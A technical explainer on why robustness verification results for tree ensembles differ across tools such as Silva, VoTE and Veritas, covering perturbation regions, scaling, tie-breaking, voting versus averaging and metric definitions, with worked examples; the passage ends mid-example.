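# Reproducing robustness verification results for tree ensembles across different tools

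## Tree ensembles, robustness and formal verifiers

A tree ensemble is a machine learning model that adds or averages the outputs of many decision trees. The two common kinds are random forests and gradient-boosted models. Practitioners favour them for tabular data and also use them for tasks such as spam filtering and malware detection. A very small change to the input can change the prediction. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) shows a boosted model that mistakes an 80 km/h speed limit sign for a 30 km/h sign after barely visible changes of at most 3 brightness levels out of 256.

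A formal verifier for tree ensembles is a program that takes a trained model, an input and a limit on how much the input may change, and determines whether any change within that limit alters the prediction. Running it on a test set gives the percentage of predictions that stay the same under every permitted change.

In *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Ranzato and Zanella (2020) compared their verifier Silva with an older one, VoTE, on random forests that recognise handwritten digits. For forests of 50 trees with a maximum depth of 5, Silva reported 17.8% robustness and VoTE 14.2%. They wrote that the reasons for the difference were unclear and that finding them would require inspecting VoTE's source code. However, the two figures were for different forests, which came from separate training runs with the same settings and differed slightly in accuracy (85.8%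 and 86.1%). VoTE's developers, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, later ran both tools on identical models. In *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021), they report that the tools gave equal counts of robust samples wherever they had solved the same number of images.

### From an input to a class

A decision tree is a set of nested comparisons applied to an input, which is a list of numbers called features. The input starts at the root. Each internal node it reaches compares one feature with a fixed number, the split threshold, and sends the input to the left or right branch depending on the result. When the input reaches a leaf, the number stored there is the tree's output.

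Each comparison on the path to a leaf involves a single feature, so the inputs that reach that leaf form a box, with a lower and an upper limit (possibly infinite) on each feature. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) explains that the boxes of one tree divide the input space along its axes. Every input lies in exactly one box. Some trees have nodes that combine several features, but widely used libraries such as scikit-learn and CatBoost do not normally build them.

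An ensemble sends the same input through all its trees. A random forest takes the mean of the resulting leaf values, and a gradient-boosted model takes their sum. The two differ more in training, since the trees of a forest grow on random subsets of the data, while each tree in a boosted model is trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. But a verifier analyzes only the finished models, which differ only in the division by the number of trees and whatever final function the library applies to the total.

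Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, describe the two-class case. The boosted model passes its sum s through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−s), and predicts the positive class if the result exceeds ½, which happens exactly when s is positive. A forest whose leaves hold probabilities needs no sigmoid and predicts the positive class if the mean exceeds ½. With more than two classes, each class has its own score, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

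A model with two trees and two features is enough to work through by hand:

- Tree 1 returns −0.6 if x1 ≤ 99 and +0.3 otherwise.
- Tree 2 returns +0.2 if x2 ≤ 50.5 and −0.1 otherwise.

The model predicts class 1 when the sum of the tree outputs is positive. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) uses the same rule. The sample (100, 50) gets +0.3 from tree 1 and +0.2 from tree 2, so its score is 0.5 and the model predicts class 1.

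### What a verifier decides

Each sample has a perturbation region, the set of changed inputs that the verifier must consider. In most work on tree ensembles, this region contains the inputs in which no feature differs from the sample by more than a fixed amount, the perturbation radius ε. Kantchelian and colleagues also treat regions that limit the number of changed features or the sum of the changes.

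A sample is stable if the model gives it the same class everywhere in its perturbation region. A counterexample is an input in that region that the model puts in a different class, so a stable sample has none. A sample is robust if it is stable and the model classifies it correctly. Ranzato and Zanella distinguish stability from robustness, and the difference matters in their measurements. One of their small forests, with five trees of depth 5, was stable on 20.2% of the test digits and robust on 18.0%. The other 2.2% were stable but misclassified.

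In the two-tree model, the four combinations of leaves give these sums:

| Inputs | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Sum | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 99, x2 ≤ 50.5 | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.4 | no |
| x1 ≤ 99, x2 > 50.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.7 | no |
| x1 > 99, x2 ≤ 50.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 | yes |
| x1 > 99, x2 > 50.5 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 | yes |

Now let ε = 1. The second feature can range from 49 to 51, which crosses the threshold at 50.5, so both leaves of tree 2 are reachable. Stability then depends on whether x1 can equal 99. If it can, all four rows are possible, the minimum is −0.7 (at (99, 51), for instance), and the sample is not stable. If x1 must stay above 99, the first two rows are ruled out, the minimum is 0.2, and the sample is stable.

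Both answers are correct, and the arithmetic is exact in both cases. They differ because one tool checks a square region that includes an edge the other leaves out. In the literature, Ranzato and Zanella define a region that includes changes of exactly ε, while Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani define one that excludes them.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a sample as stable when a counterexample exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that never reports a sample as stable is sound. A verifier is complete if it decides every sample correctly given enough time and memory.

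In practice, a verifier sometimes runs out of time on a sample and returns an unknown verdict. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani set a limit of 60 seconds per image and found that, on a forest of 75 trees with depth 5, Silva left 91 images undecided and VoTE left 84. Better programming will reduce such numbers but is unlikely to eliminate them, because Kantchelian and colleagues proved that merely finding an input with a positive score is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows moderately with the size of the model. The proof turns each clause of a logical formula into a small tree, so that the ensemble can reach a positive score only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports the same difficulty in experiments, where verification time grew exponentially with model size.

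A counterexample is also easier for an outsider to check than a verdict of "stable". Anyone can run the counterexample through the original model and see whether the class changes, but there is no comparable test for a "stable" verdict.

### Why sampling cannot prove stability and a finite check can

Testing many points in the region is an alternative to using a verifier, but it can miss every counterexample. In the two-tree model, when x1 = 99 is allowed, all the counterexamples lie on the edge of the square where x1 = 99. If a tester draws x1 uniformly from the real numbers between 99 and 101, the probability of drawing exactly 99 is zero. A million draws would produce only the scores 0.5 and 0.2, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the sample is stable.

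Real models have such slivers too. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) examines a boosted model of 100 trees that uses four features to predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. One rule was that the model should not predict sliding at sites far from a river bank or similar free face when the shaking is weak. Evaluating the model on a uniform grid of 1.6 billion points took 184 seconds and revealed no violation. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution, found a violation of the same rule in 0.19 seconds.

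The violations occupied a strip about 5 metres wide in a feature that ranges over more than 3 kilometres, narrower than one step of the grid. Kumar's rule applies to one fixed region of the input space, which held about 2% of the grid points, rather than to the neighbourhood of a sample, but the reasoning carries over. A uniform grid is a crude way to search, and adversarial attacks, which are algorithms that look for counterexamples, would probably do better. But they cannot certify that none exists, so a failed attack guarantees nothing. A successful attack shows only that the nearest counterexample is no further away than the one it found, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*.

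Testing every possible point is infeasible. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of digit images that Ranzato and Zanella used, has 784 pixels with whole-number brightness. If each pixel's brightness can fall by one, stay the same or rise by one, there are up to 3^784 images to test, a number with 375 digits. With real-valued features, there are uncountably many points.

A proof is possible because the output of a tree ensemble is constant inside certain boxes. For any choice of one leaf from each tree, the inputs that reach all the chosen leaves form the intersection of the leaf boxes, which is either empty or itself a box. Every input in that box collects the same leaf values and so receives the same class. Zhao and colleagues state as a lemma that these boxes cover the whole input space, do not overlap, and have a constant prediction each. A verifier therefore needs one evaluation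 for each non-empty box that meets the perturbation region. If none of them yields a different class, the sample is stable, and the proof covers every point of the region, including its edges. For the two-tree model, that means at most four evaluations, one for each row of the table.

The number of cases to check is finite but can be very large. Kumar's model has 100 trees and 2,380 leaves, about 24 per tree, which gives up to about 10^137 ways of picking one leaf per tree. Nearly all of these combinations are impossible, since no input can have a feature both below 2 and above 3. The trees contain 2,280 comparisons spread over four features, which can divide the input space into at most about 10^11 boxes. That is still a lot of boxes to visit one at a time, and the limit would be far higher with hundreds of features. Practical verifiers differ mostly in how they avoid visiting every box.

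### The main tools

VoTE, developed by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, checks forests and boosted models for robustness and other user-supplied requirements. Silva, from the University of Padova, handles the same two kinds of model and returns a set of counterexamples when a sample is not stable. Veritas, which Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) introduced in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, treats robustness as one case of a general maximisation problem and gives upper and lower bounds if the user stops it early. The mixed-integer method of Kantchelian and colleagues computes the distance from a sample to its nearest counterexample. The clique method of Chen and colleagues computes a guaranteed lower bound on that distance, and the exact value when the problem is small. VeriGB, by Einziger and colleagues, translates a gradient-boosted model into a formula, and an SMT solver then either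 proves stability or returns a counterexample.

The distance to the nearest counterexample and a verdict at a fixed ε give nearly the same information, since one can recover the distance by repeating the check at different radii. However, the distance alone doesn't determine the verdict when ε equals that distance. For the sample (100, 50), the nearest counterexample is (99, 50), at a distance of exactly 1, so the verdict at ε = 1 depends on whether changes of exactly 1 count.

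### When two verifiers must agree

Two sound and complete verifiers given the same function, perturbation region and property must agree on every sample that both finish, because whether a counterexample exists does not depend on the search method. If one reports a sample as stable and the other produces a counterexample, at least one of these conditions does not hold, and an investigator can find out which. Either the tools checked different properties or regions, converting the model to one tool's format changed the function, the tools rounded numbers differently, or a program contains a bug.

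A proof of soundness does not rule out the last two possibilities. Ranzato and Zanella prove that their algorithm is sound and complete for trees that compare one feature at a time. But the theorem covers the algorithm on paper, using exact real numbers, and not the C program of about 5,000 lines that users run.

Two tools contradict each other on a sample only if they return opposite definite verdicts, not if one of them returns unknown. For example, on a test set of 1,000 samples, one tool might prove 600 stable, find counterexamples for 300 and run out of time on 100, while a faster tool proves 640 stable, finds counterexamples for 330 and leaves 30 undecided. The published figures would be 60% and 64% stable, even though the tools might not contradict each other on any sample. The slower tool's results put the true share between 60% and 70%, and the faster tool's put it between 64% and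 67%. Ranzato and Zanella report such ranges for their larger forests, for example 41.3% ± 1.4 stable for one with 50 trees.

Bounds can also leave cases undecided, even without a time limit. If a tool guarantees only that the nearest counterexample is at least 0.8 away, its result doesn't show whether one exists within ε = 1, even if the true distance is 1.2.

Equal totals can also hide contradictions. Two tools that both report 600 stable samples may still contradict each other on 20 samples, if each tool reports 10 as stable that the other reports as unstable. Only a sample-by-sample comparison can distinguish contradictions from missing verdicts.

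## Giving every tool the same perturbation region and the same metric

Two verifiers can check different inputs even when ε = 1 in both. Ranzato and Zanella include changes of exactly ε (a closed region), while Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani exclude them (an open region). *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) also uses an open region.

A sample that is stable on one region is also stable on any smaller region inside it. Enlarging a region, for instance by adding its edges, can make a stable sample unstable but cannot make an unstable sample stable. If the tool with the larger region reports a sample as stable and the tool with the smaller region, contained in the larger one, finds a counterexample, the difference in region did not cause the contradiction.

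### Open and closed limits

In this example, a single feature has the value 100, the radius is ε = 1, and a tree node sends the input left if x ≤ k and right otherwise. The table lists the branches that some permitted value of x can reach.

| Threshold k | Closed, real numbers (99 to 101) | Open, real numbers (between 99 and 101) | Closed, whole numbers (99, 100, 101) | Open, whole numbers (100 only) |
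|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | both | right | both | right |
| 100.5 | both | both | both | left |
| 101 | left | left | left | left |

For real numbers, open and closed limits give different results only in the first row, where x = 99 is the only value that goes left. They agree at k = 101 because every value in both regions satisfies x ≤ 101. Whether the region includes its endpoint therefore matters only at the lower end under this split rule, and only at the upper end in a library that sends x < k to the left.

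For many models, open and closed limits give the same verdict. The scikit-learn library normally places a threshold halfway between two neighbouring values of the feature among the training samples at that node, so values of 99 and 100 give a threshold of 99.5. If a sample's features and ε are whole numbers, the limits of its region are whole numbers too, and none can equal 99.5.

This protection is incomplete. If the node's training samples include 98 and 100 but not 99, the threshold is exactly 99. Such gaps are common deep in a tree, where nodes receive few training samples. Choosing ε = 0.5 also removes the protection, since the region around 100 then starts at 99.5.

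Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found that Silva and VoTE gave equal counts on identical models. This may be because thresholds almost never fell on a region's boundary in a way that affected the counts, or because the programs used the same boundaries even though the papers define them differently.

### Checking the code against the paper

A particular run may not check the same region that a paper defines. The GitHub documentation for *VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles)* says the core program takes the input domain as an input, together with the model, so whoever writes the calling script helps choose the limits. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations* (2023), used VoTE with a definition that gives every pixel its own pair of limits and includes both limits in the region. A copy of Silva's documentation on Socket,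 a site that lists software packages, gives the split as x < k, while the Silva paper gives it as x ≤ k.

Three small models are enough to find out which perturbation region a tool uses. Each has one tree with one threshold and a different class in each leaf. The sample is 100, ε is 1, and the thresholds are 99, 100.5 and 101. Standard floating-point arithmetic represents all these numbers exactly, so rounding the inputs cannot affect the result.

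| Unstable at | What the tool does |
|---|---|
| 99 and 100.5 | includes the lower limit and splits with x ≤ k |
| 100.5 and 101 | includes the upper limit and splits with x < k |
| 100.5 only | excludes the limit that matters for its split rule |
| all three | uses a radius larger than 1 |
| none | uses a much smaller radius, or an open region over whole numbers |

The last two rows usually point to a mistake in scaling.

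### Real or whole-number features

With whole-number pixels and an open region of ε = 1, no pixel can change, so every sample is stable and the robustness figure equals the accuracy. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani avoid this because they allow fractional changes, such as a pixel going from 100 to 100.3.

The papers' descriptions of the perturbation region are not reliable. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2019), count 2^784 possible perturbations of a digit image, which means two options per pixel. But their definition gives each pixel infinitely many options, or exactly one if pixel values must be integers. Ranzato and Zanella count 3^784, which is correct for integer values and a closed region, although their algorithm works on real intervals.

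A verifier that searches the real numbers can find counterexamples that no image file could contain. Suppose tree A returns +0.5 if x ≤ 100 and −0.1 otherwise, and tree B returns 0 if x ≤ 100.5 and +0.3 otherwise. Their sum is +0.5 up to 100, −0.1 above 100 and up to 100.5, and +0.2 above that. For a pixel of 100 and ε = 1, a real-valued search correctly reports a counterexample at 100.3. A search over whole numbers finds a positive score at 99, 100 and 101, and correctly reports the sample as stable.

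A "stable" verdict over the real numbers also holds for whole numbers, because the whole numbers are part of the region. A counterexample carries over only if some whole-number input reaches the same leaves. A gap like the one in this example occurs only if two thresholds fall between the same pair of neighbouring whole numbers, or if one falls on the lower number and the other between the two. If all thresholds end in .5, there is no such gap.

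### Scale and valid range

One brightness level on a scale from 0 to 255 is 1/255, or about 0.0039, when pixels are scaled to run from 0 to 1. Both the Silva paper and the 2019 VoTE paper describe this change as 0.5%. A reader who entered 0.005 on the normalised data would allow changes of 1.275 levels. The region around 100 would extend past 101 and reach the right branch at k = 101, which the region for ε = 1 never does.

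Silva's command line does not prevent users from setting a radius on the wrong scale for their data. An example in the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, sets the perturbation to "l_inf 64". That is a quarter of the range for raw pixels, but on data scaled to [0, 1] it covers every possible input. Standardisation also divides each feature by its own standard deviation, so a single ε allows a different change in each feature's original units. If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years and incomes one of 20,000 euros, ε = 0.1 allows changes of 1.5 years and 2,000 euros. A tool that works in the original units needs a separate radius for each feature to match this.

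Published results for the same dataset often use very different radii, so there is no reason to expect their percentages to match. For Sensorless, a dataset of electric drive signals, Ranzato and Zanella use 0.01 and Devos and colleagues use 0.08. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, in *Beyond Robustness* (2022), use 0.20 on two of the dataset's eleven classes.

Results can differ greatly even when two papers state the same ε. In 2019, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani reported that a boosted model with 50 trees of depth 10 was robust on 16.0% of the test digits, which took 23,292 seconds to verify. Ranzato and Zanella trained a boosted model with the same library, number of trees and depth, ran VoTE on it and got 92.4% in 5 seconds. Both papers specify ε = 1 on pixels from 0 to 255, and the models have similar accuracies (95.7% and 95.3%). The published settings do not show what caused the gap.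 It may come from different training defaults or from a mistake in scale, since a region that is far too small produces a robustness figure close to the accuracy.

Clipping means cutting the region off at the limits of the valid feature range. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani give two formulas for a change in lighting, one that clips the result to [0, 1] and one that subtracts a darkening offset and adds a brightening offset. Without clipping, darkening a black pixel by 2 produces a brightness of −2.

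For most tree ensembles, clipping the region to the valid range does not affect the verdict. Thresholds normally lie between values in the training data, so a pixel of −2 follows the same branches as a pixel of 0. The verdict can change only if a threshold lies outside the valid range, which happens when a dataset uses special codes. Suppose missing ages appear as −1 and a tree splits at −0.5 to separate them from real ages. With ε = 1, a baby aged 0 can reach the branch for missing ages unless the tool clips at 0.

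### The norm and features that change together

The norm combines the changes in all features into a single distance. The L∞ norm takes the largest change, the L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, and the L0 norm (strictly speaking, not a norm) counts the changed features. If the only counterexample changes two features by 1 each, its distance is 1 under L∞ and 2 under L1 and L0. With ε = 1 and a closed region, the sample is unstable under L∞ and stable under L1 and L0.

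Limits on where changes may occur matter just as much. In their 2019 experiments, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested a random forest with 25 trees of depth 10 on two perturbation regions, both with a radius of 1. The forest was robust on 74.8% of the test images when pixels could change only within a 5 × 5 window anywhere in the image, and on 25.7% when all 784 pixels could change at once.

Calzavara and colleagues describe the perturbation region more generally. Each feature has its own interval of permitted changes and a cost for changing it, and a budget limits the total cost. An interval of [0, 0] fixes a feature. If every change costs 1 and the budget equals the number of features, this is the usual L∞ region, but with a budget of 1 only one feature can change. Anyone who copies the radius from such an experiment and leaves out the budget will verify a much larger region.

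Categorical features cause trouble because many libraries and preprocessing scripts represent them as several columns. With one-hot encoding, a colour becomes three columns for red, green and blue, with a 1 in one column and a 0 in the others. Changing red to green therefore changes two columns, from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). A region that treats the columns as independent numbers also contains (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), which don't correspond to any colour.

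The usual threshold for such a column is 0.5, so a small ε has no effect. At ε = 0.5 with closed limits, the red column can fall to 0.5, which satisfies x ≤ 0.5 and counts as "not red", while the green column can rise only to 0.5, which still counts as "not green". The verifier therefore examines an object without a colour, and any counterexample that depends on it is meaningless.

If colours cannot change in the application, the simplest solution is to fix all three columns. If they can, Veritas is an option, because Devos and colleagues' formulation accepts constraints beyond an interval for each feature. If a tool accepts only intervals, the user can run it once for each colour, with the columns fixed at the valid combination for that colour. The sample is stable only if every run proves the class that the model gave to the original sample. A script that uses the model's prediction for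 the recoloured sample as its reference would miss cases where changing the colour alone changes the class.

### Five metrics from two yes-or-no answers

Ranzato and Zanella define five metrics as shares of the whole test set, based on whether each sample is correctly classified and whether it is stable. Robustness is the share that is correct and stable, and fragility is the share that is correct but not stable. Vulnerability is the share that is wrong and stable, meaning no permitted change can correct the mistake. Breakage is the share that is wrong and not stable. Stability is robustness plus vulnerability.

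Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 samples correctly, and 900 of those are stable, as are 40 of the 50 misclassified samples.

| | Stable | Not stable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 (robustness 90.0%) | 50 (fragility 5.0%) |
| Wrong | 40 (vulnerability 4.0%) | 10 (breakage 1.0%) |

Stability is 940 out of 1,000, or 94.0%. Devos and colleagues describe another common metric, "adversarial robustness", which is the share of correctly classified samples that have no counterexample. Here it is 900 out of 950, or 94.7%. The same verdicts therefore give 90.0%, 94.0% or 94.7% depending on the metric, and an author could call at least two of these figures "robustness".

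The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. Ranzato and Zanella give figures for two random forests with trees of depth 5, to which the last column adds the share of correct samples that are robust:

| Trees | Accuracy | Robustness | Stability | Robust share of correct samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76.1% | 18.0% | 20.2% | 23.7% |
| 25 | 85.6% | 19.2% | 19.7% | 22.4% |

The larger forest scores better on robustness, and the smaller one scores better on the other two metrics. The smaller forest leads on the last metric because it classifies fewer samples correctly, which makes the denominator smaller.

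Dividing robustness by accuracy gives the share of correctly classified samples that are robust. Converting either measure into stability also requires the vulnerability, which many papers omit.

Misclassified samples can also make tools appear to contradict each other when their results are compared sample by sample. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's definition requires the model to give the correct label throughout the region, so a misclassified sample fails immediately. A stability check only requires the model's prediction to stay the same throughout the region, so the same sample may pass. In the example, the two checks would produce opposite results on 40 samples without any error in either tool.

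The mean distance to the nearest counterexample, which Devos and colleagues call "empirical robustness", is a different kind of metric and does not determine any of these percentages. Suppose the nearest counterexample is at distance 2 for every sample in one model, while in another model half the distances are 0.5 and half are 3.5. Both means are 2, but at ε = 1 the first model is stable on all samples and the second on only half. Authors also need to say how they treat misclassified samples. If the mean over 950 correctly classified samples is 2.0, including 50 misclassified ones at distance 0 lowers it to 1.9. Averaging guaranteed lower bounds instead of exact distances can lower it further. The individual distances are more useful than their mean because anyone can use them to compute the percentage for any ε.

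### The same test samples

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani shuffled the 70,000 MNIST images and kept 15% (10,500) for testing. Ranzato and Zanella used the standard test set of 10,000. Devos and colleagues drew 500 correctly classified samples at random from each of four test sets. With 500 samples, a figure near 50% typically varies by about two percentage points by chance.

*Beyond Robustness* illustrates the problem with an artificial example that uses a single small tree and two test sets of only ten points each. The tree's accuracy is 0.9 on both sets, but its robustness is 0.7 on the first and 0.4 on the second, because more points in the second set lie close to a class boundary. Calzavara and colleagues propose a stricter metric, resilience, which also requires the model to be stable on every possible input in a small neighbourhood of the sample. The tree's resilience is 0.4 on both sets.

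Different test images probably also contributed to the unexplained gap between Silva and VoTE. For the four random forests that VoTE finished, Ranzato and Zanella report robustness of 13.6%, 25.7%, 14.2% and 31.4%, exactly the figures that VoTE's developers had published in 2019. The match suggests that Ranzato and Zanella ran VoTE with its own training script and random split, but ran Silva on the standard test set.

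Still, two random test sets of this size would typically differ by about half a percentage point by chance, and the largest gap was 3.6 points. Confusing stability with robustness would not explain the gap either, because Silva's two figures for forests with these settings were 18.3% and 17.8%. The remaining possible explanations are the separately trained forests and errors in the programs. The project *Formal Verification of Machine Learning Models* compared the two tools and found bugs in both.

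Using one tool's model with another tool's test set creates a worse problem, because the test set may include images the model was trained on. Of 10,500 images drawn at random from all 70,000, about 9,000 belong to the standard training set. If the model was trained on that set, its accuracy on those images will be too high, and its robustness probably will be too. The safe procedure is to save the test samples to one file, number them and give every tool that file.

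### What the specification must contain

Before running anything, the investigator should write down the following:

- the test samples, by file and number, with their correct labels
- the units of each feature and any scaling, with the exact factors
- the norm, the radius for each feature in those units, and any limit on how many features may change or where
- whether the region includes its lower and upper limits
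- which features take only whole numbers
- the valid range of each feature, any special codes such as −1 for missing values, and whether the region stops at the valid range
- which features are fixed, and which columns must change together
- whether the verifier compares the outputs in the region with the model's original prediction or with the correct label, and what counts as a change when two classes tie
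- the metric, as a numerator and a denominator, and how unknown verdicts enter each of them

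## Deciding when the predicted class has changed

A verifier needs a rule that turns the trees' outputs into a class before it can recognise a counterexample. Tools and libraries use different rules, so two tools can search the same input region for the same trees and return opposite verdicts.

### Ties

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani define the prediction as the class with the highest score (the argmax) but give no rule for when two classes share that score.

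Ranzato and Zanella cover ties explicitly. Their classifier returns the set of all classes with the highest score. A sample is stable if the union of these sets over every point in its region equals the sample's own set. A sample with the set {7} is therefore unstable if even one point in its region has the set {2, 7}. This happens with the adversarial image in their paper. A forest of 100 trees classifies the original image as a 7, but after changes of at most one brightness level, 2 and 7 tie for the highest score.

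The library determines whether a user of the forest would notice the change. Forests in scikit-learn choose the class with NumPy's argmax function, which returns the first of several equal maxima. With the digits in numerical order, a tie between 2 and 7 is resolved as 2, so the image is a real counterexample. If the tie were between 7 and 9, the library would still return 7, but the sample would be unstable under Silva's definition.

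The pseudocode in the Silva paper would not have produced this image. It outputs a set of counterexamples only if their classes do not include the original class, and {2, 7} includes the original class, 7. The program probably differs from the pseudocode here, so anyone who needs to know how Silva handles ties can find out by testing it on a small model.

Returning all the top classes can be less strict than returning only the first. Suppose the original sample is tied between classes 2 and 7, and its region contains one point that is clearly a 2 and another that is clearly a 7. The set of classes collected over the region is {2, 7}, the same as for the original sample, so the sample counts as stable. A library that resolves the original tie as a 2 would count the sample as unstable, because it predicts a 7 at the second point.

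Changing the −0.1 leaf of tree 2 to −0.3 creates a tie in the two-tree model. In an open region with ε = 1 around the sample (100, 50), x1 stays above 99, and the reachable sums are 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The sample is in class 1, so the verdict depends on whether points with a sum of 0 are also in class 1.

The model predicts class 1 only for positive sums, so a tie (a sum of 0) goes to class 0. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, assigns a tie to class 1 because it counts a score equal to the threshold as positive. Silva's definition returns both classes. The two-class search by Devos and colleagues accepts a counterexample only if its probability lies strictly on the other side of ½, so a tie never counts as a change. The table adds a sample from class 0, (98.5, 52), whose reachable sums are −0.9 and 0.

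| Treatment of a tie | (100, 50), class 1 | (98.5, 52), class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| goes to class 0 | not stable | stable |
| goes to class 1 | stable | not stable |
| returns both classes | not stable | not stable |
| never counts as a change | stable | stable |

All of these verdicts are defensible, but only one row matches the deployed model.

Ties matter mainly in forests with deep trees. A leaf of a fully grown tree usually holds training samples from a single class, so each tree gives one class a probability of 1. With 100 trees, each class's average probability is then a multiple of 0.01, and two classes can easily tie at 0.40. Leaf values in boosted models have many decimal places, so exact ties are rare, although rounding can create or break a tie in either kind of model.

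The verifier and the application can also use different thresholds. A fraud detector might raise an alarm at a probability of 0.3, which corresponds to a boosted score of ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. The lowest possible sum in the original two-tree model, with the −0.1 leaf, is −0.7, so at that threshold the model predicts class 1 everywhere and every sample is stable at any radius. A verifier that uses a threshold of 0 would still report counterexamples.

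### Averaging probabilities or counting votes

Suppose a forest has three trees and two classes, and a sample reaches leaves with the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.6). The averages are 0.567 for the first class and 0.433 for the second, so averaging predicts the first class. If each tree instead votes for its most probable class, the second class wins by two votes to one.

The two rules can also contradict each other about stability, in both directions:

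- If a permitted change moves only tree 1, to a leaf with (0.6, 0.4), the average for the first class falls to 0.467. The class changes under averaging, but the vote remains two to one for the second class.
- If a permitted change moves only tree 2, to a leaf with (0.6, 0.4), the average for the first class rises to 0.633 and the class stays the same. The vote is now two to one for the first class, so the class changes under voting.

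Forests in scikit-learn average the trees' probabilities. Devos and colleagues define random forests the same way, as do Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani. Silva supports both averaging and voting, but the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms gives "max", Silva's name for voting, as the default. Anyone who runs Silva on a scikit-learn forest without changing this option will verify a different classifier from the one scikit-learn runs.

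Ranzato and Zanella measured both rules on the MNIST digits with ε = 1. These are some of their results for forests trained with the entropy criterion, one of two standard ways to choose splits:

| Trees | Depth | Accuracy, voting | Accuracy, averaging | Stability, voting | Stability, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 67.5% | 76.1% | 9.6% | 20.2% |
| 50 | 5 | 83.4% | 85.4% | 20.8% | 24.2% |
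| 5 | 25 | 91.3% | 91.3% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| 50 | 50 | 96.6% | 96.6% | 41.3% ± 1.4 | 41.3% ± 1.4 |

For the smallest forest, the voting rule halves the stability figure. Some of that drop may come from ties, since five trees often split their votes 2–2–1 among ten digits, and a new tie counts as a change under Silva's definition.

Ranzato and Zanella conclude that the difference between the rules becomes negligible as forests grow, but their figures suggest that depth matters far more than the number of trees. The two rules give identical results with 5 trees of depth 25, but still differ by 3.4 percentage points with 50 trees of depth 5. This is probably because leaves in deep trees often give one class a probability of 1, which makes their probabilities the same as their votes and also makes ties common.

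Boosted models built with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost add the leaf values instead of counting one vote per tree, so the size of each value matters. In the original two-tree model, the point (100, 50.7) gets +0.3 and −0.1, which sum to +0.2 and give class 1. If each tree cast one vote, the result would be a tie, and the sample (100, 50) would be unstable under Silva's definition even when x1 stays above 99. Silva has a third option, "softargmax", and Ranzato and Zanella report using a softmax scheme for their CatBoost models. The softmax function turns the summed scores into probabilities without changing their order.

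An investigator can easily detect a wrong setting before any verification by running the verifier with a radius of 0 and comparing its predicted class for each sample with the library's. Comparing only accuracy is a weaker check, because two rules can make the same number of mistakes on different samples.

In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) trained random forests with scikit-learn, but deliberately treated them as voting classifiers and verified them with Silva. Their robustness figures are correct for the voting classifier, but the same trees could give different figures under scikit-learn's prediction function, especially as their depth was only 4 or 6. They used 25 or 101 trees because an odd number of votes cannot tie between two classes. Ties are still possible with more classes, as the 2–2–1 split shows. In Silva, two classes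 can still tie because a tree whose leaf holds equal probabilities votes for both.

### Reducing many classes to pairs

Many verifiers accept only models with two classes, so Calzavara and colleagues kept just the digits 2 and 6 from MNIST. Their forest of 25 trees with depth 4 was robust on 90% of these images for changes of 0.005 to normalised pixels (about 1.3 brightness levels). Ranzato and Zanella's forest of 25 trees with depth 5 was robust on 19.2% of images of all ten digits for changes of one brightness level. The two forests also differ in training and voting, but telling two digits apart is much easier than telling ten apart, and a reader who saw only "MNIST" in both papers could mistake the gap for a difference between methods.

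To apply a two-class verifier to a model with more classes, users usually compare the classes in pairs, which Devos and colleagues call the one-versus-other strategy. To compare class 0 with class 1 in a forest, the user keeps every tree and replaces each leaf's probabilities with the probability of class 0 minus that of class 1. The new model has a positive score exactly where class 0 scores higher than class 1. In a boosted model, where each class has its own trees, the user combines the trees of the two classes and negates the leaf values in class 1's trees.

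An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any class other than the original one. Robustness, as defined in the earlier sections, means that no such attack exists. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts the class the attacker has chosen. For instance, an attacker who wants the model to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign fails if the model classifies it as a yield sign.

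For a targeted attack, the chosen class must beat every other class at the same point. The pairwise method looks for a point where it beats class 1, then for a point where it beats class 2, and so on. Devos and colleagues proved that success in every pair does not guarantee a successful attack. Their counterexample is a forest with three trees, three classes and the features age, height and body mass index (BMI). Each leaf holds counts for classes 0, 1 and 2:

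- Tree 1 returns (5, 2, 4) if age < 40 and (5, 18, 12) otherwise.
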